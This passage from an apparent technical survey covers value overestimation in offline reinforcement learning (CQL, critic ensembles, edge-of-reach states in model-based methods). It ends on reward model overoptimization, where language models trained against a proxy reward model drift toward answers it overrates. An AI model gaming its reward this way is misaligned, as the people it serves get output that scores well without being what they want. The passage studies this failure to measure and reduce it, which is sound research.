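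| hopper-medium-expert | +3.7 million | +66 | −43.2 |

Only CQL avoided overestimating on all three. BEAR's error of 1,399 on the mixed data shows that keeping the policy close to the data does not always keep its value estimates accurate. But the errors are averages over many states, so CQL may still have overestimated in some of them.

The price of CQL is a bias that depends on how rare an action is, not on how wrong its value is. In the proof, a policy that always takes one action lowers its estimate at each step by

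α · (1/p − 1)

where p is the probability of that action in the data. An action recorded half the time costs α, and one recorded 1% of the time costs 99α, even if the critic had valued both correctly.

This is a problem when the recorded actions are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. *RankQ* (2026) notes that CQL can push values down without limit. A later version, Cal-QL, stops lowering them at the value of a reference policy, but still favors recorded actions over all others. Excessive caution may also partly explain why CQL scored only 58.5 on hopper-medium in a comparison published in 2025, while several newer methods scored above 100.

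Wang and colleagues try to penalize only harmful unseen actions. Their method, DOSER, adds noise to an action, has a diffusion model restore the original, and treats the action as unfamiliar if the restoration error is large. A learned model then predicts the next state. If that state is familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state reached by the best familiar action, DOSER rewards the unfamiliar action. Otherwise it pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible return. DOSER does better than earlier methods, especially on data from poor policies. It doesn't rely on the critic's value for the unseen action itself, but it depends on the model to predict that action's result correctly.

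### The edge of the allowed range

Overestimation of unseen actions is still the main challenge in this field, according to *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Recent work has found that critics tend to overrate extreme actions. Yue and colleagues noticed that when values diverged, the policy's actions moved to the limits of what the robot could do, such as maximum force at a joint.

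*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested this on several datasets. The researchers trained critics using only recorded actions in the Bellman targets, then searched for the action each critic rated highest. The table shows the average size of the actions as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, plain critic | Highest-valued, with layer normalization |
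|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 62% | 95% | 94% |
| Ant-like robot, very large maze | 81% | 98% | 98% |
| Ant-like robot, U-shaped maze | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| Robot hand with a pen | 84% | 99% | 99% |

The critics never used unseen actions in their targets, so bootstrapping from overrated actions cannot explain the result. A more likely cause is that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. If the estimated value is rising where the data end, it keeps rising to the edge of the allowed range, and the highest-valued action is there. With many joints, a rise along just one of them can move the chosen action away from the data. The critics had little or no evidence for preferring these actions, although the table does not prove that the actions are bad, since maximum force is sometimes right.

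Layer normalization hardly changes this. *WOMBET* (2026) gives a formula for the limit it places on the output:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s, a)‖

Here w stands for the last layer's weights and ψ for the normalized signals. If w has length 50 and ψ has length 16, no Q-value can exceed their product, 800. But an action whose true value is 100 could still be estimated at 700, and the estimates could keep rising to the edge.

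Layer normalization is much better at preventing divergence. Yue and colleagues found that it makes the effect of an update fade with distance, which breaks the self-excitation loop. They tested it with only 1% of the recorded steps from nine robot datasets. Without layer normalization, values diverged in every algorithm they tried, including CQL and methods that keep the policy close to the data. Adding layer normalization raised CQL's total score on the nine tasks from about 50 to 300. It made little difference on the full datasets.

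To correct the slope of the value estimates outside the data as well, PARS, the method from the 2025 study, trains the critic to assign the lowest possible return to made-up actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits. This lowers the estimates outside the data without much effect on the values of actions the robot can take. Penalizing impossible actions too close to the limits made performance worse. PARS also multiplies all rewards by a constant. Together with layer normalization, this makes the network distinguish more finely between similar actions, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on distant ones. In one of the largest simulated mazes, PARS scored 66, compared with 22 for the best earlier method tested.

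*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) argues that most remedies for overconfident value estimates restrict the agent too much. It tries to improve the critic's estimates for unseen actions that lie between recorded ones or close to them. A network has data on both sides of an action that lies between recorded ones, but it has to extrapolate beyond the data.

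Stabilizing values can also reduce reward. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tested layer normalization on an online agent learning to control a simulated walker, using 32 pairs of runs. An automatic check flagged runaway value growth in 17 runs with a plain critic and in none with layer normalization. But in the pairs where neither run was flagged, the agent with layer normalization earned about a third as much reward as the agent with the plain critic.

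## Ensembles of critics in offline reinforcement learning

Conservative Q-learning lowers an action's value because the action is rare in the dataset, even if the critic has valued it correctly. An ensemble of critics that started from different random weights allows a more selective rule. The agent lowers its estimate of an unseen action's value more when the critics' estimates differ more. When the estimates are close, it lowers the value only a little and may take the action. The rule works only if the critics' estimates differ for the actions they overrate.

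### From disagreement to a penalty

An agent can act on the lowest of its N critics' estimates, or on a lower confidence bound:

mean − β · standard deviation

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the minimum has much the same effect, as An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, explain. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

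expected minimum ≈ m − σ · Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The minimum lies about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with 2 critics, about 1.5 with 10, and about 3.0 with 500. Doubling the penalty from 1.5 to 3.0 takes fifty times as many critics, and a penalty of 4 standard deviations would take about 19,000. With a lower confidence bound, the agent can increase the penalty by raising β, without adding critics.

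Suppose the critics value a familiar action at 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar action at 110, with a standard deviation of 10. The lower of two critics' estimates is about 99.4 for the familiar action and 104.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar action. With ten critics, the lowest estimates are about 98.5 and 94.6, so it chooses the familiar one. But if the estimates for the unfamiliar action also had a standard deviation of 1, even the lowest of 500 would be about 107, and the agent would still choose that action.

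### How many critics SAC-N needs

An and colleagues started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with two critics and a bonus for keeping the policy random. Their version, SAC-N, changes only the number of critics. Leaving out the bonus, every critic learns towards the same target:

r + γ · min Qⱼ(s′, a′), with the minimum over the N critics

The policy also maximizes the minimum of the critics' estimates. The researchers tested SAC-N on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert trained online. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. The table also includes EDAC, their version of SAC-N that diversifies the critics.

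| Dataset | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | Critics in SAC-N | EDAC | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 | 65.9 | 10 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 | 101.6 | 50 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 106.5 | 110.3 | 500 | 110.1 | 50 |
| Walker, medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 | 92.5 | 10 |
| Walker, expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 | 115.1 | 10 |
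| Robot hand with a pen, human data | 4.3 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 100 | 52.1 | 20 |

Across all 18 locomotion datasets, SAC averaged 16.2, CQL 73.7, SAC-N 84.5 and EDAC 85.2. SAC-N used 10 critics on every half-cheetah dataset, 20 on every walker dataset except the expert one, and 200 or 500 on the hopper datasets. Some of these critic counts are higher than necessary because the researchers tried to keep the settings similar for each robot. Five critics or fewer were enough for the replay datasets, which record an agent's experience while it was still learning.

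Because the networks are small and run in parallel, training with 500 critics took only about twice as long as with two and used about four times as much memory. SAC-N's scores may be hard to reproduce, however. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) includes a table of previously published results in which SAC-N scores only 40.8 on the hopper-medium data, while EDAC scores 101.7, almost the same as in the original study.

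### Why critics agree on unseen actions

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the way the critics extrapolate. On a recorded action, all of them learn the same target, so their values nearly coincide. Their disagreement about a nearby unseen action then depends on their gradients, which describe how fast each critic's value changes as the action changes. Moving a distance k from the recorded action in direction w changes critic j's value by about

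k · ⟨w, ∇Qⱼ⟩

where the angle brackets pick out the part of the gradient that points along w. If this part is the same for every critic, they all raise or lower their estimates together.

Suppose a robot has two motors. With each extra unit of force at the left motor, both critics' estimates rise by 1. With each extra unit at the right motor, one critic's estimate rises by 0.2 and the other's falls by 0.2. If the robot pushes 3 units harder with the left motor, both estimates rise by 3 and the critics still agree, whether or not the push helps. An agent that maximizes the lower estimate will therefore push harder with the left motor. This may partly explain why critics' highest-rated actions so often lie at the edge of the allowed range.

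The researchers also proved a limit on how much the critics disagree. If the critics' gradients all have length 1 and the least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, then there is a direction in which the variance of their estimates at distance k from the original action is at most k²ε/d, where d is the number of action dimensions. For a robot with three motors and a lowest similarity of 0.99, the standard deviation of the estimates one unit away in that direction is at most 0.06, although each estimate may have changed by far more.

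On the hopper-medium data, SAC-N did much worse when even the least similar pair of critics had similar gradients. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a critic with a different gradient, which would explain why SAC-N needs hundreds of critics. Similar gradients are unsurprising because the critics share the same data, architecture and targets. Training them on different data may not make them differ enough. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ensembles show little diversity in practice even when each critic learns from a separate part of the dataset.

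EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) penalizes the critics for having similar gradients at recorded actions. Their values at those actions stay close, but their gradients differ, so they disagree more when the action moves away from the recorded one. With 50 critics on the hopper-medium data, adding this penalty raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6. But on hopper data from a random policy, it lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) used the penalty in a different algorithm and found that it helped prevent the critics' uncertainty from collapsing.

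### Shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that this can raise some estimates instead of lowering them. They compared two ways of calculating the target:

shared: r + γ · (mean − standard deviation of all critics at s′, a′)

independent: r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′), using only critic i's own estimate

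With independent targets, the agent subtracts the standard deviation of the critics' estimates only when it chooses actions, so the result is never higher than their mean. With shared targets, the critics learn from targets that already include this subtraction, and they generalize from them to other actions. Lowering a network's output for one input can raise its output for another, so the subtraction can increase some value estimates.

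For example, suppose the critics' standard deviation is 1 for action A and 4 for action B, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that, because of how the networks generalize, lowering the target that depends on B by 1 raises the value of A by 0.5. Subtracting B's standard deviation of 4 lowers that target by 3.6, which raises A by 1.8. After subtracting A's own standard deviation of 1, A's estimate is still 0.8 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, each critic's error at B carries over to A in the same way, but it increases the critics' disagreement there. If the errors at A and B are uncorrelated, the standard deviation at A grows to about 2.1, and the agent subtracts that full amount from A's estimate.

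The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, but the effect also occurs in simple linear models. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems and discarded those in which the values would have diverged. In 221 of the remaining problems, shared targets gave at least one estimate a bonus.

In another test, the policy always moves right through a one-dimensional world, and a stretch in the middle has no data. Value estimates should be fairly certain for states to the right of the gap but less certain for states to the left, even if the data cover them well, because the policy will have to cross the gap. Critics with independent targets showed this pattern. Shared targets also gave reasonable lower bounds in this example, so they do not always fail.

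The difference was much larger in mazes where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching the goal. The researchers' algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets, subtracts 4 or 8 standard deviations, and can add a penalty similar to CQL's. On one dataset from the largest maze, it scored 72.6 with 64 critics and 46.8 with 4, while the best earlier method they compared it with scored 39.6. Shared targets failed completely in the mazes with either 4 or 64 critics, although the code for the two kinds of target differed in only two lines.

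On the simpler locomotion data, using the lowest of four critics as a shared target worked about as well as giving each critic its own target. With 64 critics, the shared target did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's results barely changed. Results from SAC-N and EDAC show that shared targets can still work well on such tasks if the number of critics is tuned, but An and colleagues did not test either method in the mazes. Other methods that give each critic its own target include those in *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Real-Time Diffusion Policies for Games* (2025).

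### Cheaper ensembles

MSG trained about nine times slower with 64 separate critics than with one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that need less computation and work well in image classification. A multi-head network has one shared body and a separate output for each ensemble member. A multi-input multi-output network takes several copies of the input and makes one prediction for each. In a batch ensemble, the members share most of their weights, but each rescales the signals differently.

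With 64 members, the multi-head network trained at 88% of the speed of a single critic, the multi-input network at 61% and the batch ensemble at 29%, compared with 11% for separate networks. All three were competitive on locomotion, where the batch ensemble did best. They failed with most settings in the mazes, likely because members that share a network body also share its errors.

*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) keeps the critics separate but uses fewer of them and trains on larger batches. This also strengthens the penalty on unseen actions.

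### One network that imitates an ensemble

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, replaced the ensemble with a learning problem whose correct answer they knew in advance. They fixed a network g with random weights and trained another network, u, by bootstrapping on a made-up reward:

g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

With this reward, g is the correct value function. If g gives 5 now and 4 at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is 1.4, and 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5. u can learn to match g if the data cover everything the policy will do. If the policy later leaves the data, nothing in the data corrects u there, and bootstrapping carries the mismatch back to earlier states. The squared difference between u and g measures the uncertainty.

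Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half of this squared difference equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble of independently trained critics. The method should therefore have the same strengths and blind spots as an ensemble.

The experiment used a grid world with four coloured doors. The data came from an expert that always failed at certain tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before each episode, the agent could reject some door colours and then had to attempt one of the others. On the largest grids, an agent that rejected colours at random earned an average return of 3.4. Rejecting the most uncertain colours raised this to 4.6 with 3 critics and 6.5 with 35. The single-network method reached 6.7.

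Random network distillation, which measures only how new a situation is, scored 2.3, less than random rejection, although a modified version reached 5.6. Most combinations of task and grid were in the data, so novelty at the start did not predict well which tasks would go wrong. These results are good evidence that disagreement between critics can detect more than novelty. But the tasks went wrong because the policy later had to enter situations outside the data, which is the kind of problem an ensemble should detect.

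### Updates restricted to low-uncertainty actions

An agent can also use disagreement to decide which actions to learn from. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) take the action the policy would choose in the next state and move it a limited distance in the direction that raises the lower confidence bound fastest. The Bellman target then uses the value of the adjusted action. The adjustment shrinks to zero during training. The method improved two existing offline algorithms.

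The method needs only the two critics that most agents already have. It takes half the difference between them as the standard deviation and sets β to 1, so the lower confidence bound equals the lower of the two estimates. Its new step is to move the agent towards actions that score well on this bound.

The disagreement between two critics is a very noisy measure of uncertainty. If each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, their estimates of the same value will be within 2 points of each other about 11% of the time. The search may favour actions where this happens by chance and both estimates are too high. Limiting the size of the adjustment reduces this risk.

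### Does disagreement show which values are wrong?

An ensemble's error has a part that all the critics share and a part that differs between them. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) describes the difference between the critics' average and the true value as

B + ε

where B is a systematic bias and ε is random noise from initialization and training. Disagreement gives information about ε but not about B. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, make the same point about online agents. Their method therefore assumes a minimum level of uncertainty even when two critics agree exactly.

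An and colleagues found that critics disagree more about random actions than about recorded ones. They also tested whether more disagreement alone is enough by training an ensemble to disagree about the values of recorded actions. The table shows the results on the walker's expert data.

| Method | Return | Average Q-value | Standard deviation, recorded actions | Standard deviation, random actions |
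|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added disagreement, weight 50 | 511 | overflow | not available | not available |
| Added disagreement, weight 100 | 20 | −95 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Added disagreement, weight 200 | 368 | −929 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| EDAC | 5,236 | 392 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

With a weight of 200, the critics' estimates for random actions varied even more than EDAC's did, but the agent still failed. Their estimates for the recorded actions also varied, so the agent penalized good actions too. These penalties add up through bootstrapping. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 10 from every next-state value lowers the estimated value by nearly 1,000. The penalty therefore needs to be much larger for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. Adding more critics to CQL, which already penalizes unfamiliar actions, did not help much either. Its score on the hopper-medium data fell from 61.9 with 2 critics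 to 43.7 with 100.

An action can be unfamiliar without being overrated. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) penalizes actions for their novelty alone. It trains its novelty measure before the agent starts learning and then freezes it, so the penalty contains no information about the critics' errors. It still performed comparably to ensembles. A later version, in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), did better than other ensemble-free methods on most locomotion datasets. Much of the benefit of ensembles on these tasks may therefore come from avoiding unfamiliar actions, whether or not the critics overrate them. However, ensemble methods do more than imitate the data, since SAC-N and EDAC chose a wider range of actions than CQL and still scored higher on average.

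The best penalty strength also varies between tasks, which suggests that disagreement does not match the size of the errors very well. Upadhyay measured disagreement among networks that estimate the value of a state. In single runs, subtracting one standard deviation from the targets gave a score of 77.4 on the walker-medium data, compared with 82.5 without the subtraction, and 13.7 on the hopper replay data, compared with 58.1. Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes needed their extra CQL-like penalty when the data came only from experts. They believe an ensemble cannot judge bad actions well if the data contain no examples of them.

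Disagreement among critics can still prevent a serious mistake. In an example from *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026), one robot has to put down an object where another can pick it up. The value function greatly overrated the centre of the room, where the second robot had never trained and could not pick up the object. When the researchers weighted the values by an uncertainty estimate, the first robot chose the next-best place. The example shows that an uncertainty estimate can change a decision, but not how often the change would be correct.

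Comparing disagreement with measured value errors is a more direct test. Zanger and colleagues describe the two as well correlated in practice, although their main experiments measure returns. The earlier results from the simulated puzzle task support this claim, but only for averages over groups of actions. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) made the comparison for reward models and found a correlation of only 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42.

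## Value errors when an agent trains in a learned model of its environment

In offline model-based learning, a dynamics model learns from the dataset to predict the next state and reward, and the agent then trains inside this model. The agent can try actions that are not in the dataset, but it may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Most methods therefore focus more on measuring the dynamics model's uncertainty than on the critic.

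### MOPO's penalized reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of dynamics models that each predict an average and a spread for the next state and reward. Their algorithm, MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), starts from a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and samples the result from a model. It continues for only one or five steps because errors build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. A soft actor-critic agent then trains on a mixture of these imagined steps and recorded ones.

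MOPO lowers the predicted reward r̂ where the models are uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · max ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖, with the maximum over the models

Here ‖Σᵢ‖ is the size of the spread that model i predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the predicted reward is 5, the models' spreads are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and λ is 1, the agent receives 5 − 1 × 1.5 = 3.5.

The theory behind this assumes an uncertainty measure that is never smaller than the model's true error. With a suitable λ, a policy's return in the penalized model is at most its return in the real environment, so a policy that does well in the penalized model also does well in reality. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the spread they use is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption.

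The penalty often helped. In one test, the data showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO's average return was 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best episode in the data. But on hopper data from a mixture of medium and expert policies, MOPO scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it.

### Which measures tracked the model's error

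Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty measures with the model's true error. They trained policies without any penalty and selected five whose returns the model greatly overestimated. They put the simulator into each imagined state, took the same action, and compared the simulator's next state with the predicted one. In an easier test, they checked the models on recorded data from policies other than the one that supplied the training data. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the squared prediction error.

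| Measure | Half-cheetah, recorded data | Hopper, recorded data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest gap between two models | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
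| One model against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines each model's predicted spread with the differences between the models' average predictions. It did best or tied for best in every column, though MOPO's measure did nearly as well. On the half-cheetah, all four of the better measures did clearly worse with policies that exploited the model, which are the policies a penalty has to stop.

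Adding models to the ensemble improved the correlation in some settings and lowered it in others, depending on the robot, the dataset and the measure. It also changes the size of any measure based on a maximum, since a larger ensemble is more likely to contain an extreme prediction, so λ needs adjusting too. The ensemble standard deviation changed much less.

The model's error grew on average with the length of the trajectory, but within a single trajectory it came in spikes, after which the predictions often became accurate again. Lu and colleagues therefore tested each measure as a detector of spikes. For the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93, but its average precision was only 0.25, so across thresholds roughly three in four alarms were false. It was worse at detecting inputs far from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the most distant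 10% of inputs, compared with 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors. The model sometimes predicts accurately far from its training data, and the measure can then correctly stay low.

An automatic search for the best settings on twelve datasets chose much longer trajectories than MOPO had used. The best length was between 37 and 47 steps on six datasets, and on four of those the search chose the ensemble standard deviation as the uncertainty measure. It chose MOPO's measure on two of the three datasets where five or six steps worked best. The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2.

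An ensemble's disagreement can rank prediction errors well and still be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the dynamics model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. At 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction error, but only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction, when 68% should have been. One reason is that the software gives every ensemble member the same average state after each step, so their differences cannot accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. A larger penalty weight λ can correct a constant factor, but here the gap between disagreement and error widens with the length of the trajectory. Singh tested only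 one robot with one gait and did not train a policy.

### Failure with a perfect model

These comparisons all concern errors in the predicted next state. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) removed those errors by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, while keeping the short trajectories and everything else the same. Since the simulator has no uncertainty, the penalty is zero, and MOPO and its successors become the same algorithm. According to MOPO's theory, this should be ideal.

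The table shows the scores of MOBILE, a stronger successor to MOPO, and of RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, real simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
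| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure. That description fits the results on the walker datasets and two of the hopper datasets, but the score hardly changed on two of the half-cheetah datasets.

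Prediction errors also don't explain the critic's overestimates when an agent trains in a learned model without a penalty. On the walker's medium-expert data, the critic's estimates grew beyond 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, inflated rewards from the model could explain this only if they were around 100 million per step. The model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as in the real simulator, and a reward of 3.96 at every step forever is worth only 396.

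### States at the edge of reach

The cause is the length of the trajectories. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, the dataset covers positions from 0 to 10 metres, and the robot can move up to 1 metre per step. In an imagined trajectory of five steps, it can get as far as 15 metres, but it can pass 14 metres only on the last step. Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach" for states that some policy can reach at the final step but no policy can reach earlier.

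For each step, the critic updates its value estimate for the starting state, using a target that includes its estimate for the ending state. No imagined step starts beyond 14 metres, so the critic uses its estimates for states beyond that distance in its targets but never updates them directly, however many trajectories the agent generates.

If the critic overrates the position at 15 metres by 450, the target for the step that leads there is too high by about 446. Four steps before the end, the error is still about 432. The policy then learns to head for 15 metres, so more of the targets include this overestimate. Because a network generalizes, raising the estimate at 14 metres can also raise the estimate at 15, and the values can keep growing as they do for unseen actions in a fixed dataset. An agent with full-length episodes would continue from 15 metres and learn the position's actual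 value.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a simple two-dimensional world with the true dynamics and trajectories of 10 steps instead of 30. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for states it had never acted from. Its value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. The agent learned the task when the researchers corrected the critic's values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training.

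### Critics disagree where the model is certain

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty on the dynamics model's uncertainty. It uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics and adds EDAC's penalty for similar gradients. Ten critics were enough on almost every dataset. In the two-dimensional world, the critics' estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states than at states within reach. Sims and colleagues show this in a plot and give no false-alarm rate. However, RAVL behaved almost exactly like the agent with corrected values. On the benchmark, it worked with both the learned model and the real simulator.

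The same critics restrict the agent less in RAVL than in EDAC, where they penalize any action far from the recorded ones. RAVL's imagined data contain the policy's own actions, and its critics' estimates differ mainly for states that the imagined trajectories reach only at their final step.

The dynamics model's uncertainty correctly reflected the error in its predictions, but not the error in the critic's values. With the real simulator, the uncertainty and the prediction error were both zero, while the critic's values were badly wrong. MOPO's proof is still valid, but it assumes that the agent finds the best policy in the penalized model, and short trajectories prevent this.

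Sims and colleagues think MOPO's penalty helps with a learned model largely by accident, because dynamics models tend to be less certain far from the dataset, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between the penalty and the variance of the critics' estimates. Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The comparison is indirect, since neither measure is the actual value error.

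Dynamics models for these benchmark robots are also unusually accurate over short trajectories. When the models are less accurate, an agent may need both kinds of penalty. On tasks with camera images, RAVL did better when Sims and colleagues kept the dynamics penalty as well.

### Longer trajectories

Another way to rely less on the critic's values at the end of a trajectory is to put the end farther away. After H imagined steps, the target for the first state is in effect

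r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ · r at the last step + γᴴ · Q at the end

With a discount factor of 0.99, the final Q-value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. The rest of the value estimate comes from imagined rewards, which are often more accurate than the critic.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) built on the analysis by Sims and colleagues and trained an agent this way, with no uncertainty penalty. Its method, NEUBAY, uses 100 dynamics models and ends a trajectory only when their disagreement exceeds a threshold, by default the highest disagreement found in the dataset. Trajectories often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Layer normalization made this possible by keeping the predicted states bounded. In one test without it, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps.

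Stricter disagreement thresholds made the agent much worse, even though they stop the model earlier and so should make the imagined data more accurate. Over twelve locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 with the default threshold, 45.1 with the threshold at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, and 22.5 at the 90th. In the collapsed runs, the stricter thresholds had increased the value errors, and the critic's estimates were far above the returns the agent earned.

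NEUBAY's average score of 80.1 is close to the 83.6 of the best method with explicit pessimism, but penalties can still help when trajectories are long. Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score on the hopper-medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. In mazes, where the model is hard to learn and rewards are rare, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competing model-based method.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) lengthens trajectories by having the model predict the result of several actions at once. If each prediction covers ten actions, a trajectory of 100 steps needs ten predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. The agent chooses among action sequences proposed by a policy that imitates the data, and the method needs no uncertainty penalty. On long manipulation tasks with up to 100 million recorded steps, the method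 did better than other offline model-based methods.

Errors in the model can still cause errors in the values. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in the worst case, the critic's error is at least

β · ε · γ / (1 − γ)

apart from a term for the limited real data. Here β is the share of imagined data in training and ε is the limit on the model's error. With a discount factor of 0.99 and half the data imagined, the multiplier on ε is 49.5. A penalty can reduce the resulting overestimation at a cost in reward. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a larger λ narrowed the gap between a four-legged robot's imagined and simulated returns, but also lowered the imagined reward for the task.

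*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared critics' value estimates with returns from real trajectories. For agents that had trained offline in a learned model, the gap stayed large throughout training. On one task, which was to make a four-legged robot run using camera images, an offline agent seemed to suffer less from its overestimates.

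## Language models optimized against a reward model

A reward model usually stays fixed while a language model trains against it, so its errors cannot grow through bootstrapping as a critic's can. But training can still push the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward and use the term gold reward for a better score that stands in for what people want. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward falls.

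### A large model in place of human judges

Researchers need far more preference labels to trace this fall accurately than they can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

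The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. This does not change the language model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence:

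KL = average of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), over answers from the optimized policy π

Here π₀ is the starting policy. If it gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the optimized policy always gives that answer, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

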